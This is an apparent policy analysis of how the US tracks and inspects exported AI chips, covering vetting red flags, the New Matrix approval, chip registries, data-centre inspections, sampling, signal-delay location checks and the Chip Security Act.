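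A seller that sees a red flag can go ahead with the sale if its inquiries settle the doubt. Otherwise, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expects it to request an advisory opinion or apply for a licence. A sales manager who told staff never to ask resellers where the servers were going would be doing what BIS calls self-blinding. The instruction would not protect the company, and investigators could use it as evidence that the company suspected the answer.

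The standard is strict about facts a seller knows or avoids learning, but much looser about facts it never comes across. Under BIS's general guidance, a seller that sees no red flags may accept what its customer tells it, unless a specific rule requires more. The November 2026 rule, for example, requires chip exporters, foreign foundries and data centres to examine their customers' ownership.

Companies in a supply chain don't have to pool what they know about a sale, which is a serious weakness because the chain is long. Suppose a server builder sells 30 servers to a distributor, which sells them to a reseller, which sells them to a young data-centre company. The builder sees a routine order from a large customer. The distributor may notice that the reseller has ordered twice as much as usual, but resellers do win big contracts. Only the reseller learns that a company in a third country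 is paying, and only the shipper knows that the delivery address belongs to another freight firm. Together these facts would justify stopping the sale until somebody had explained them, but each company has only one of them.

The vetting form that foundries attach to their quarterly reports gives a good idea of what BIS regards as suspicious. It has 21 yes-or-no questions, in four groups:

- The legitimacy of the customer. The foundry checks, for example, whether the customer's address is invalid, whether a supposedly civilian company shares its address with a military facility, and whether public records contradict its account of its business.
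- Screening of the customer's name, address and senior staff against the Consolidated Screening List, the US government's combined list of restricted parties.
- The customer's parents, subsidiaries and ultimate owners, and the other parties to the deal. This includes whether any of them have their headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country.
- General red flags, such as an order too large for the customer's size, an unusually high price, or payment from an unconnected company abroad.

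A "yes" does not forbid the sale, but the foundry must write down how it resolved the point. The foundry itself decides whether the explanation is good enough, even though it wants the order. BIS can read the explanation afterwards in the quarterly report. This is still better than the arrangement for most resellers, who do not have to send BIS their reasoning.

Many of the questions can be answered from public information. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that sellers use specialised software to search company filings for links to restricted parties, which would make hidden ownership easier to find. They rate such checks as moderately effective. Only a company involved in the deal can answer the remaining questions, which concern prices, payments and freight. A government that relied only on its own searches would miss these signs, so there is good reason to give sellers part of the work, even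 though they have an interest in the result.

Comparing the declared use with the buyer's line of business can expose an implausible order, but it does little against a company founded to buy chips, which can call itself an AI business from its first day. A harder test to pass is whether the buyer has the means to do what it declares. NVIDIA rates the H200 at up to 700 watts, so 100 servers with eight chips each could draw 560 kilowatts, not counting other components or cooling. A real data centre of that size has a building and an electricity contract that can support the load. The January 2026 rule already requires exporters to give BIS the chip's peak power consumption, and BIS could compare the total for the order with the electricity supply at the declared site.

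### The approval of New Matrix

Reporting from November 2026 suggests that when BIS vets companies itself, it can miss or discount warning signs that a seller would have to investigate. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that the Commerce Department had cleared New Matrix, a Beijing company, to assemble H200 servers. The company's office was empty, and it had ties to Wise Road, a Chinese firm on a US blacklist. AiSeek's *US approves New Matrix for H200 chips* (2026) adds that New Matrix was 17 months old and that its website showed no employees, vacancies or company history. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* mentions a second approved company and ties to sanctioned military suppliers.

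The foundry form did not apply to this decision, but it shows how visible the warning signs were. A checker using it would have had to consider the address, the possible link to a listed company and, depending on the order, whether the quantity suited the company's size. The question about a missing website would not have raised a concern, because New Matrix had one. Comparing the chips with the company's stated business would have supported the application, because a company that says it assembles AI servers has an obvious use for AI chips.

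None of this proves that New Matrix was a front. A server assembler might use a contractor's factory and hardly need an office, and investors often set up new companies for new projects. The link to Wise Road may not have barred the sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security has written a rule that would extend the restrictions on listed companies to affiliates they own, but its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends the rule until 10 January 2027. Whether the rule would cover New Matrix depends on the size of any shareholding. Officials may therefore have known about the link and approved the application lawfully, in which case better reporting would not have changed the outcome.

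Another possible explanation is haste. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. Hurried staff are less likely to look into an address, but linking that pressure to this decision would be a guess.

The number of chips involved may be small. Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). He was speaking about H200 exports in general, months before the New York Times published its findings. AiSeek puts H200 shipments to customers based in China at less than 1% of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July, but gives no figure for New Matrix. Approval of an export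 also does not show that the chips were diverted.

The case is still evidence against the assumption that the record names the real user. Applicants under the January 2026 rule must give more information about a buyer than almost any other US rule on AI chips requires, and BIS and other agencies review the applications. If a company that reporters struggled to find can pass that review, a form that a small reseller fills in without any outside review deserves less trust. BIS cleared New Matrix to assemble servers, so even a flawless check on the company would not have shown who was going to run them.

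### Proposals to record later transfers

One proposal for closing the gap in the stock account would require companies to notify BIS whenever more than 100 AI chips change hands. Ideally, both parties would report the transfer, so BIS could match the chips leaving one company's stock with those entering the other's. To invent a sale, a company would then need a partner willing to claim chips it did not have and to account for them if an inspector came.

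BIS has required similar reports for other goods. Exporters must report every six months if they ship more than 100 thermal imaging cameras of certain types to a group of mostly allied countries without an individual licence. They must give the buyer, the models and any serial numbers. An older rule covers powerful computers bound for countries in the EAR's Computer Tier 3 group. By the end of the month after the shipment, the exporter must send BIS the end user's name and address, the waybill number and the machines' serial numbers. BIS also requires the number of the Chinese end-user certificate for shipments that have one.

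These precedents weaken the objection that serial numbers are too much to ask of exporters. They do less to show that reports can follow a product through its later life. Both duties fall on the exporter, and neither obliges a foreign owner to report when it sells a camera or a computer on. (Exporters also send BIS separate reports that feed the Wassenaar exchange, but for most goods these give only the item's classification, the number of units and the country.)

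A threshold of 100 chips would exempt small transactions, but the system would then cover fewer chips. The Osaka company's sale of 64 chips would fall below the threshold, and the inspector would still find 80 chips unexplained. The largest sale of H200 servers that needed no notice would be twelve servers, which contain 96 chips. If the rule applied to each sale separately, a company could legally sell twelve servers every month and never report. Adding up each seller's sales to each buyer over a year would fix that, though both companies would have to keep count.

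Counting chips also treats very different products alike. A hundred H200s have a combined TPP of 1,583,200, about 13% of the 12,000,000 at which the new control on remote access begins. A hundred chips that just reach the main control threshold of 4,800 total 480,000, or 4%. A threshold in TPP would reflect computing power better. But a warehouse clerk can count boxes without knowing the chips' specifications, and a reporting rule for small resellers should probably be simple enough for a clerk to apply.

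A chip registry, a proposed central record of each chip's serial number, holder and location, would go further. The parties would update it at every transfer. An inspector could print a current list of the Osaka company's 960 serial numbers, and the second company's list would include the 64 chips it had bought. The registry would also show each chip's history, so if a chip turned up in China, investigators could see who had last accepted responsibility for it. That is a much better starting point than the name of a distributor that sold it two years earlier.

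The first entries would be difficult to collect. Chip designers could register new products at the factory, but operators would have to declare the chips they already have, and some of those arrived without a valid licence. Few companies would volunteer evidence against themselves, so BIS might have to promise leniency for chips declared by a certain date. It has already allowed bona fide operators to keep using chips with doubtful histories, and it could make registration a condition of similar permission.

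#### Cost

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimates that an entry in the Automated Export System takes three minutes and a licence application takes 29.7 minutes. A notice with a dozen fields should also take a few minutes. Most of the cost would come from the work behind the notice, especially keeping serial numbers correct through repairs and moves and finding out who owns each buyer. Large cloud companies already track their equipment, so the extra burden would be heaviest for small resellers and operators.

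Companies might also get little help from the Commerce Department. *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the department as emphasising enforcement while engaging less with industry. Companies will make more mistakes in a new reporting system if nobody answers their questions, and honest mistakes would produce false alarms.

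BIS would have to deal with those alarms. Avellar and Grunewald describe an agency with a small budget and outdated technology. The administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in the 2027 fiscal year, but they think even that amount would not fully close the gap. They propose an online platform where companies upload their documents and language models do much of the reviewing. Automatic matching would suit transfer notices, since the task is mostly comparing two numbers and two names. An official would still have to call the companies when the numbers differed.

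#### Secrecy

A complete registry would show how much computing power every AI company has and where it is located. Competitors, thieves and hostile intelligence services would all want this information, and a single breach could expose all of it. Foreign companies and their governments may also dislike letting an American agency continuously monitor data centres in their countries, particularly when some of those companies compete with American ones.

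The government already protects export filings from publication, and it could restrict a registry in the same way. It could also collect less, leaving out prices, customers and workloads and recording only the serial number, holder, site and date. That would be enough for a stock account, but BIS would learn nothing from it about end use. There is a similar precedent for foundries, whose contracts may prevent them from analysing a customer's confidential design files. In 2025, BIS based more of the rules on facts that a foundry or packaging company can verify without those files, such as the manufacturing process and the number of transistors.

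#### Foreign resellers

The companies whose reports matter most are also the hardest to supervise. US law applies to foreign resellers, but BIS cannot easily tell when one has failed to file a notice about a sale BIS doesn't know about. A further duty to report the sale will not deter a reseller that is willing to break the licensing rules. On this view, a registry would collect excellent data, but only about honest companies.

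That objection is right about individual notices but less convincing about linked records. If the designer, the server builder and the distributor all report accurately, the registry will list 240 chips as held by a named reseller. Even if the reseller reports nothing, BIS can see that the chips have no later entry and ask where they are. The reseller can show the chips, name the next holder or not answer, and a missing answer would be a red flag for a supplier considering its next order. BIS could require suppliers to check the registry before each sale, which would give resellers a commercial reason to keep their entries up to date.

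The reseller could still name a next holder that exists only on paper. The registry would accept the false entry, just as the licensing system accepted New Matrix, and it would go undetected until somebody checked the company or went to look for the chips.

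## How a buyer's data centre is inspected

BIS sends officials abroad to look at exported goods and the companies that bought them, and it calls these visits end-use checks. In a pre-licence check, an official visits the buyer while BIS is deciding on a licence application. In a post-shipment verification, an official visits after delivery to find out whether the goods arrived and how the buyer is using them.

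In a pre-licence check, an official can test whether a buyer is real by seeing whether the company occupies its declared address and whether the building has the space, cooling and electricity for the servers on order. An official who visited New Matrix's office when the reporters did would have found it empty. But the official cannot count chips that have not yet been shipped, and a genuine, staffed data centre can still sell its servers later. Only a post-shipment verification can confirm the record of a particular chip. By then the chip may be gone, and although BIS can punish the people responsible, it is unlikely to get the chip back.

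BIS can also verify shipments that needed no licence. An American-owned company in Malaysia can buy H200s without applying for a licence, so there is no application to prompt a pre-licence check. A visit after delivery may be the first time an official sees the site.

### From choosing a site to rating it

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes five steps in an end-use check: targeting, scheduling, inspection, documentation and reporting. The audit concerned goods that might reach Russia and Belarus, but the steps apply to the bureau's end-use checks in general.

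BIS's export compliance specialists choose which sites to inspect by searching shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky shipments, buyers and destinations. An annual strategy sets their priorities, such as emerging technologies and regions of strategic concern, although the auditors found that specialists followed it unevenly. For AI chips, the choice of site also depends on what BIS has on file, and the export filings omit servers that never passed through the United States.

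Next, the specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and the inspecting official arranges the visit with the host government and the US embassy. The United States needs this cooperation to enter a building in another country, but asking for it warns the company. An operator that has sold some of its servers could use the time to borrow others or prepare an explanation. Equipping a large hall with working substitutes would take more than a few days, so short notice should help most against large diversions.

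The inspector may be an export control officer stationed abroad, a special agent or a member of a "sentinel team", which BIS sends out from the United States. After the visit, the specialist has five days to record the results and recommend a rating, and a supervisor makes the final decision. The rating determines what happens next:

| Rating | What the inspector found | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
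| Favourable | The buyer is using the goods in full compliance with the licence and the EAR | None |
| Unfavourable | There are signs of a violation, such as diversion or unauthorised use | The specialist puts the parties on an internal watch list and opens an investigative lead |
| Unverified | The inspector could not finish the check | The specialist puts the parties on the watch list and nominates them for the public Unverified List |

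Exporters cannot use licence exceptions to sell to a company on the Unverified List. For goods that need no licence, they must first get a signed statement from the company.

An inspector may fail to finish a check because the company refuses access or has left its address, or because nobody can establish what happened to the goods. The Osaka company with 80 fewer chips than its export filings suggest could be an example of the last case. If it produces an invoice and a recycler's receipt that the inspector cannot verify, the natural rating is "unverified". If the recycler says the receipt is forged, the rating should be "unfavourable". An unverified rating is weak evidence of diversion because an honest company with poor records can also receive one.

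### Inside the data centre

Avellar and Grunewald set out how BIS could inspect a site that holds AI chips. Under their plan, independent auditors could also do the inspections if BIS created a system for accrediting them. Suppose a company in Johor has declared 10,000 H200s, installed in 1,250 servers.

Before the visit, the company sends the inspectors its licence, its end-use statement, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and the logs of what arrived. It also sends the names and credentials of the staff who will receive them, so the inspectors can check who they are meeting. An indictment of three men linked to Super Micro alleges that one of them posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. The inspectors should also compare the company's list of serial numbers with the sellers' records, because a company that has diverted chips can leave them off its own list.

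On arrival, inspectors check the staff's credentials and count the servers. The count will reveal empty racks, but not whether the chips have been removed from the server cases. The electricity supply provides another rough check. At up to 700 watts each, 10,000 H200s could draw 7 megawatts before counting other components or cooling, so a site with a 3-megawatt supply cannot be running them all at full power. Even an inspector with no list can learn something from such checks. Avellar and Grunewald point out that a violation is likely if BIS believes a buyer has received a very large number of chips and the building could not hold them.

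The inspectors then compare serial numbers with the list. The server's own number is usually on the outside of the case, but the chips are inside, and reading their labels may mean switching the server off and opening it. Management software can display the numbers without a shutdown. But the operator controls that software, and people can forge both its display and the labels. Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to check the labels for signs of tampering and confirm that the equipment works.

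Better proof comes from the chip itself. An advanced AI chip contains a unique, secret cryptographic key. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with this key, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. A dummy fails because it has no valid key. A recording of an earlier answer also fails, since the number is new each time. The inspector must also check, for example by connecting directly to the server, that the answer came from the machine in the rack and not from a genuine chip elsewhere on the network. The manufacturer's records have to show which serial number belongs to which key. Otherwise, the test will prove only that the chip is genuine, not that it is the one on the list.

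This test takes time and needs a running machine, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening chips by serial number and using the cryptographic test for confirmation. The inspectors also take photographs that record the time and place, and save images of the inventory records. Their final report gives the serial numbers they verified, any discrepancies, the company's explanations and a recommendation on whether to investigate further. BIS would keep the report with the site's compliance history, where the next inspectors could consult it, as could a licensing officer when the company applied again.

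### How many chips to check

Opening 1,250 servers would disrupt the business for days, so inspectors check a random sample. Let N be the number of chips on the list, d the number missing and n the number that the inspectors check. The chance of finding at least one gap is:

P = 1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of possible samples of n chips from a list of N, and C(N − d, n) is the number of those samples that include none of the d missing chips. The fraction C(N − d, n)/C(N, n) is therefore the chance that the inspectors overlook the problem. With ten chips on the list, two missing and three checked, 56 of the 120 possible samples contain no missing chip. The inspectors then have a 47% chance of finding nothing wrong and a 53% chance of discovering a gap.

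For the 10,000 chips in Johor, the formula gives these sample sizes for a 95% chance of discovery:

| Chips missing | Share of the list | Chips to check |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% | 59 |
| 100 | 1% | 294 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2,588 |
| 1 | 0.01% | 9,500 |

A team could plausibly check 59 chips in a visit. This sample would probably reveal a large diversion, but would give only a 45% chance of detecting that 100 chips were missing. Those odds may be enough for a government that wants to make smuggling risky, but one that wants to vouch for every chip has to check almost all of them.

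Inspectors need about the same number of checks at a large site as at a small one if the same share of chips is missing. At the Osaka company, which should have 960 chips, they would need 57 checks to have the same chance of noticing that 48, or 5%, were gone. Sampling therefore saves the most work at the largest data centres.

The results are valid only if the list is complete, the sample is random and the inspectors can recognise a fake. Chips missing from the list cannot be sampled, so a company that has written its list to match its racks will pass every time. Inspectors should draw the serial numbers after they arrive and go to those machines themselves, because an operator who knows the sample in advance needs to have only those chips ready. If 500 of the 10,000 chips have been replaced by dummies with convincing labels, even checking every label will not reveal the substitution unless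 someone also tests whether the chips work.

Chips come in servers, which further complicates inspection. Suppose twelve servers, with 96 chips, are missing. If inspectors save time by opening 39 servers and checking all eight chips in each, they examine 312 chips but have only about a 32% chance of finding a gap. To raise that chance to 95%, they need to look at 275 servers, though one chip in each is enough. Removing whole servers leaves gaps in only a few places, so inspectors should spread their checks widely.

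A discrepancy may also have an innocent cause. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 NVIDIA chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, an American research centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of the chips a year because of faults. At that rate, the Johor company would replace 45 of its 10,000 chips annually. If its list is a year old, a sample of 294 has a 74% chance of including at least one replaced chip, even if the company has diverted nothing. The inspectors would need the repair records to tell whether a replacement explained the discrepancy.

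### Cameras and video tours

Avellar and Grunewald consider on-site inspections too expensive for routine use and would reserve them for risky exports. Fixed cameras are one substitute. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear material with cameras in housings that reveal any tampering. In Iraq in the 1990s, United Nations inspectors used remote-controlled cameras to monitor missile-engine test stands.

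A camera can monitor a server hall all year, unlike a visiting inspector. If the footage shows nobody removing equipment, the last inspection remains good evidence of which chips are there. Video is much less useful for establishing this initially, because it does not show the inside of the servers. Avellar and Grunewald consider remote video less robust than an in-person visit and suggest that it could follow up an earlier inspection. The operator would have to accept permanent surveillance of its staff and perhaps of other customers' equipment.

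Fake video is a serious risk now that AI can generate it in real time. Avellar and Grunewald propose giving each camera a cryptographic certificate in its hardware, so that the inspector can tell which device sent the pictures, and placing each camera in view of another. Laser scanners could also monitor the same area, so that a cheat would have to deceive two kinds of sensor at once. Data centres cannot buy the IAEA's own cameras. Avellar and Grunewald found a commercial model that seemed suitable, but could not confirm whether it adds time and location to its recordings.

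In a directed video tour, an employee carries a camera through the building and follows an inspector's instructions. The inspector might ask the employee to turn left at the next aisle, open a certain rack and hold up a newly invented code. These demands make it hard to substitute a recording, and the inspector can choose a random sample of serial numbers, as in a physical visit. A video tour is cheaper than flying a team to Johor and requires no permanent equipment. But the inspector cannot touch anything, so a replica server could pass unless the inspector also has a trustworthy way to run the cryptographic test on its chips.

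*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is more sceptical of video than Avellar and Grunewald are. CSET judged methods by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the report's three researchers, explains in an interview (Tavenner, *Should We Track AI Chips?*) that only physical inspections and signal-delay measurement met all four criteria. Video fell short on security. Avellar and Grunewald rate both forms of video as moderately effective, though they accept that someone could stage either. The disagreement is partly about the standard, since a method that CSET would not accept as sufficient by itself may still be worth using between visits.

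### Asking for chips back

BIS could have some chips sent in instead of inspecting them on site. Avellar and Grunewald describe a scheme in which BIS would pick serial numbers at random from a registry and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to the nearest US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would examine the chips and return them. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation.

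Meeting the deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country. This is more convincing in Brazil than in Malaysia, which is only a few hours' flight from southern China. Avellar and Grunewald would also require a well-known courier, whose records should make it harder to hide where a parcel came from.

Avellar and Grunewald rate "mail-in" inspections as highly effective, whereas CSET puts them among the methods that are not secure enough. Both recognise that the chip that arrives may not be the right one. Avellar and Grunewald mention replicas and swapped serial numbers, and would train embassy staff to spot them. If the staff could also run the cryptographic test, replicas should be manageable. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, because the embassies would need secure storage and trained people.

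Their claim that the burden on owners would be small is more doubtful. They argue that data centres already replace faulty chips and that returns would add only a small fraction to this work. But the Johor company replaces about 45 chips a year, and BIS would have to recall 59 to have a 95% chance of detecting a loss if 5% were missing. A single test at that standard would more than double the number of chips staff remove in a year. BIS could reduce the burden by lending replacements, as Avellar and Grunewald propose, or by drawing one sample from all the chips in a country. With a national sample of 59, however, an operator that held 1% of the country's chips and had sold them all would have a 55% chance of receiving no request.

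### Measuring signal delay

The time a chip takes to answer a network signal can also show roughly where the chip is. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this takes.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip is at most 100t kilometres away. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from the Johor company's chip after 2 milliseconds, the chip must be within 200 kilometres. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there would take about 20 milliseconds over fibre.

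Cables bend and network equipment adds delay, so the chip is normally closer than the calculation suggests, and only a fast answer narrows down its location much. An answer after 30 milliseconds puts the chip within 3,000 kilometres of Singapore, so it could be in Hainan, or in Johor on a poor connection. Grunewald, quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, says officials "can rule out that the chip is further away".

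The landmarks also have to be in the right places. The Chinese border is less than 150 kilometres from Hanoi, so a chip that answers a landmark there within 2 milliseconds is not necessarily in Vietnam. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a dense network of landmarks near the countries with the highest risk of diversion. Even a dense network could hardly distinguish two neighbouring data centres. If the Johor company sold a server to the firm across the road, the server would have a new end user but the delay would barely change.

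*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the method as much less precise than satellite positioning but harder to falsify. Satellite signals also have difficulty passing through a data centre's walls. Low precision benefits the owner, because the landmark doesn't receive the exact address or any information about the data that the chip is processing.

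#### Cost and readiness

The chips already have the hardware they need to communicate. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, NVIDIA would only have to update their firmware, the built-in software that runs them. IAPS estimated that such a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald estimate up to $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. The two estimates are not independent, since Grunewald works at IAPS. Even the higher one is tiny compared with the chip companies' profits.

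Engineers have built a basic location check for the H100, and NVIDIA has confirmed that it is developing optional software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays. The software will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200. It would be of limited use for enforcement because an owner with something to hide could decline to use it.

CSET compared delay measurement with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar. The scenarios all come from one model, so their number is weaker evidence than it seems. The result still makes sense, because a landmark can query thousands of chips a day for little extra money, while each additional site visit costs about as much as the last. But CSET warns that delay measurement has significant shortcomings, which its advocates have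 given too little attention.

#### Blind spots

A chip can respond only when it is running and has a network connection. Diversion often happens before installation, when the chip is in a lorry or a warehouse and cannot respond. SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025), which summarises a Reuters investigation, reports that American officials had hidden tracking devices in shipments they thought were at high risk of diversion. A chip that never responds after delivery is suspicious, but it could also be broken, in storage or behind a firewall.

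People can also interfere with the measurement. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a roundabout network route can make a chip look farther away, and that private high-speed lines can make it look closer. Private lines are mainly a problem for systems that assume ordinary internet speeds, which draw too small a circle around the landmark. A cautious regulator would use the speed of light in a vacuum, which gives a limit of 150 kilometres per millisecond instead of 100 and also covers radio links. That would not help if someone took over a landmark and made it report false times. CSET proposes that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks, partly to avoid conflicts of interest. It also wants a single body to know where each chip is supposed to be, even after several changes of owner.

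Avellar and Grunewald, like CSET, would use delay measurement to monitor large numbers of chips and produce leads, then send inspectors to sites where chips did not respond or seemed to be in the wrong place. This would make better use of inspectors than choosing sites from shipping records alone. The approach depends on having enough inspectors to follow up the leads, because a measurement cannot show why a chip has stopped responding.

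### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require such checks. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The sponsors then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, the last lawmaker whose consent they needed, agreed on 3 December, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

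The defence bill released on 8 December contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The House could vote on it within days, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the bill takes language from the Chip Security Act. The bill was not yet law as of 9 December.

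The version that Representative Bill Huizenga offered for the defence bill in June gives a detailed picture of the plan, although negotiators may have changed it since. Under Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, the Commerce Secretary would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for data-centre AI chips that companies export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern. It could be any of the following, among others:

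- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic statements from a reliable company, normally an American one, that it can account for all its chips and has kept secure control of them
- delay measurement through a trusted landmark server

The Secretary could choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies, so the Act would not guarantee any extra inspections. An American cloud company in Singapore might only have to sign statements, while a little-known local operator might have to accept delay measurement or audits. This resembles CSET's advice to begin flexibly, let companies test their preferred methods and decide later which to make compulsory.

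*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the word "periodic" in the committee's March text. Audits can be periodic without being random or at short notice, so a company could prepare for them. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is sensible, and the Commerce Department could fix this in its regulations. Rehman also objects to the deadlines. If the Act became law at the end of 2026, the final rule would be due a year later, and the department would have until the end of 2028 for its first assessment of stronger mechanisms. It could then take up to two more years to impose them.

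One change between March and June favoured the department. The committee's text required security mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable", while Huizenga's June amendment requires them to the extent consistent with recommendations that the Secretary will first make to Congress. The Secretary could also waive requirements that unduly burden American competitiveness, but would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

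The most important provision for monitoring in general may be the one that would let the Secretary keep a record of each chip's location and current end user, and require companies in the supply chain to supply the information. This would authorise something close to a chip registry and give inspectors the list they need. But the amendment does not require the Secretary to keep the record. The duty to add security mechanisms also applies to exports and transfers, so it would not automatically cover a chip that is already in a foreign data centre and stays there.

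#### Objections to the Act

Industry has questioned whether the technology works. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Hoefer (2025) had already argued in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that the original bill was not a viable solution and could do more harm than good. NVIDIA seems to have been more optimistic in private. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives had said they could implement the measures. The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's questions. The H100 prototype and NVIDIA's own software are stronger evidence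 than that conversation, and they make it hard to argue that the basic method is infeasible. However, nobody has yet shown how well it works on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners may be uncooperative.

NVIDIA has also campaigned against backdoors and "kill switches", which would let someone disable a chip remotely. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, replies that the Act explicitly forbids them. That overstates the June text, which does not prohibit kill switches but says that nothing in the Act may be read as directing the Secretary to require one. The same clause covers location checks that need changes to the hardware and mechanisms that would meaningfully weaken a chip's cybersecurity.

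Foreign host countries have their own concerns, because a landmark server run for the US government would regularly query machines on their territory. The amendment directs the Secretary to explain how the rules would work in countries with data privacy laws or laws that keep data within their borders, and to be flexible where necessary, but it does not give those countries a say in the result.

The Act would cost the government little. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would cost BIS $12 million from 2026 to 2031. BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at an average of $240,000 a year each, to write regulations, process licence applications, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. These tasks do not include visits to data centres, so it is unclear from the estimate who would follow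 up if a chip stopped responding.

### Past use, remote users and the days after a visit

Even a perfect inspection establishes only what was true while the inspectors were there. Suppose the Johor company rented 1,000 H200s to a Chinese developer from March to June without the licence it needed. If inspectors come in September, they will find all 10,000 chips in place, perhaps now used by a Malaysian bank. The developer will have kept the finished model. Nothing about a chip's appearance, serial number or cryptographic key shows what it was computing in the spring. The operator's usage records might, if it has kept them unaltered.

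The same is true of customers who are using the chips during the visit. A cryptographic test identifies the chip and a landmark measures the distance to it, but the customer may be anywhere in the world. This limitation could soon matter more. Chris McGuire, a former White House official cited by Shepardson and Freifeld, says the defence bill would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips.

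A favourable rating covers full compliance with the licence and the regulations, and a visit does not provide enough evidence for that unless someone has also examined the company's ownership and customers.

Visits to declared sites can also miss undeclared ones, as nuclear inspectors discovered in Iraq. The IAEA's early safeguards concentrated on routine checks of particular facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. It later began to consider everything it knew about a country when deciding what to inspect. For AI chips, the equivalent of a secret facility is a data centre that appears on no one's list, and inspectors could confirm every chip in Johor without learning about it.

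An operator can remove a server as soon as the inspectors leave. If they return a year later, a chip that disappears at a random time between visits will have been gone for six months on average before anyone notices. A smuggler who knows the date of the next visit can keep a chip's removal hidden for almost the full year. Irregular visits make that date uncertain, and cameras or delay measurements can reveal a loss sooner, but a government that relies on visits alone has to decide how many months of undetected use it can tolerate.

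## How post-shipment inspections have performed

The case for visits depends on BIS reaching enough buyers and acting on what it finds. In 2026 the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, its internal watchdog, published two reports on BIS's checks, one on exports to China and Hong Kong and the other on exports that might end up in Russia or Belarus. The auditors relied on BIS's files and interviews with its staff, so they could judge whether BIS had carried out and followed up a check, but not whether an inspector's favorable finding was correct.

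### Checks in China and Hong Kong

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined every post-shipment verification in China and Hong Kong that BIS approved between October 2019 and September 2024. It compared the files with BIS's own deadlines and follow-up rules.

| Fiscal year | Verifications | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Exports per verification |
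|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 | 1.57 million | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 84 | 2.07 million | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 62 | 2.02 million | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 238 | 1.91 million | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 174 | 1.79 million | 10,300 |
| All five years | 642 | 9.35 million | 14,600 |

BIS approved one check for about every 14,600 exports, but the export figures include everything the United States sold to China and Hong Kong, most of which export control officers would have no reason to inspect. BIS objected to a similar comparison in the Russia audit, saying that the vast majority of American exports are outside its jurisdiction and that many others, such as farm products, pose too little risk to justify a visit. The objection is sound, and the useful figure would be the share of controlled, high-risk shipments that BIS checked, which was not calculated in the audit. The auditors replied that BIS still needed a systematic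 way to find the riskiest shipments, even if the comparison was weak.

Even with that figure, we would know little about AI chips. Until January 2026, BIS refused almost every application to send the most powerful ones to China, so few could lawfully be there to inspect. The China audit also did not cover third countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, where many of the most important buyers are. The audit is more useful as evidence of how BIS handles the checks it decides to make.

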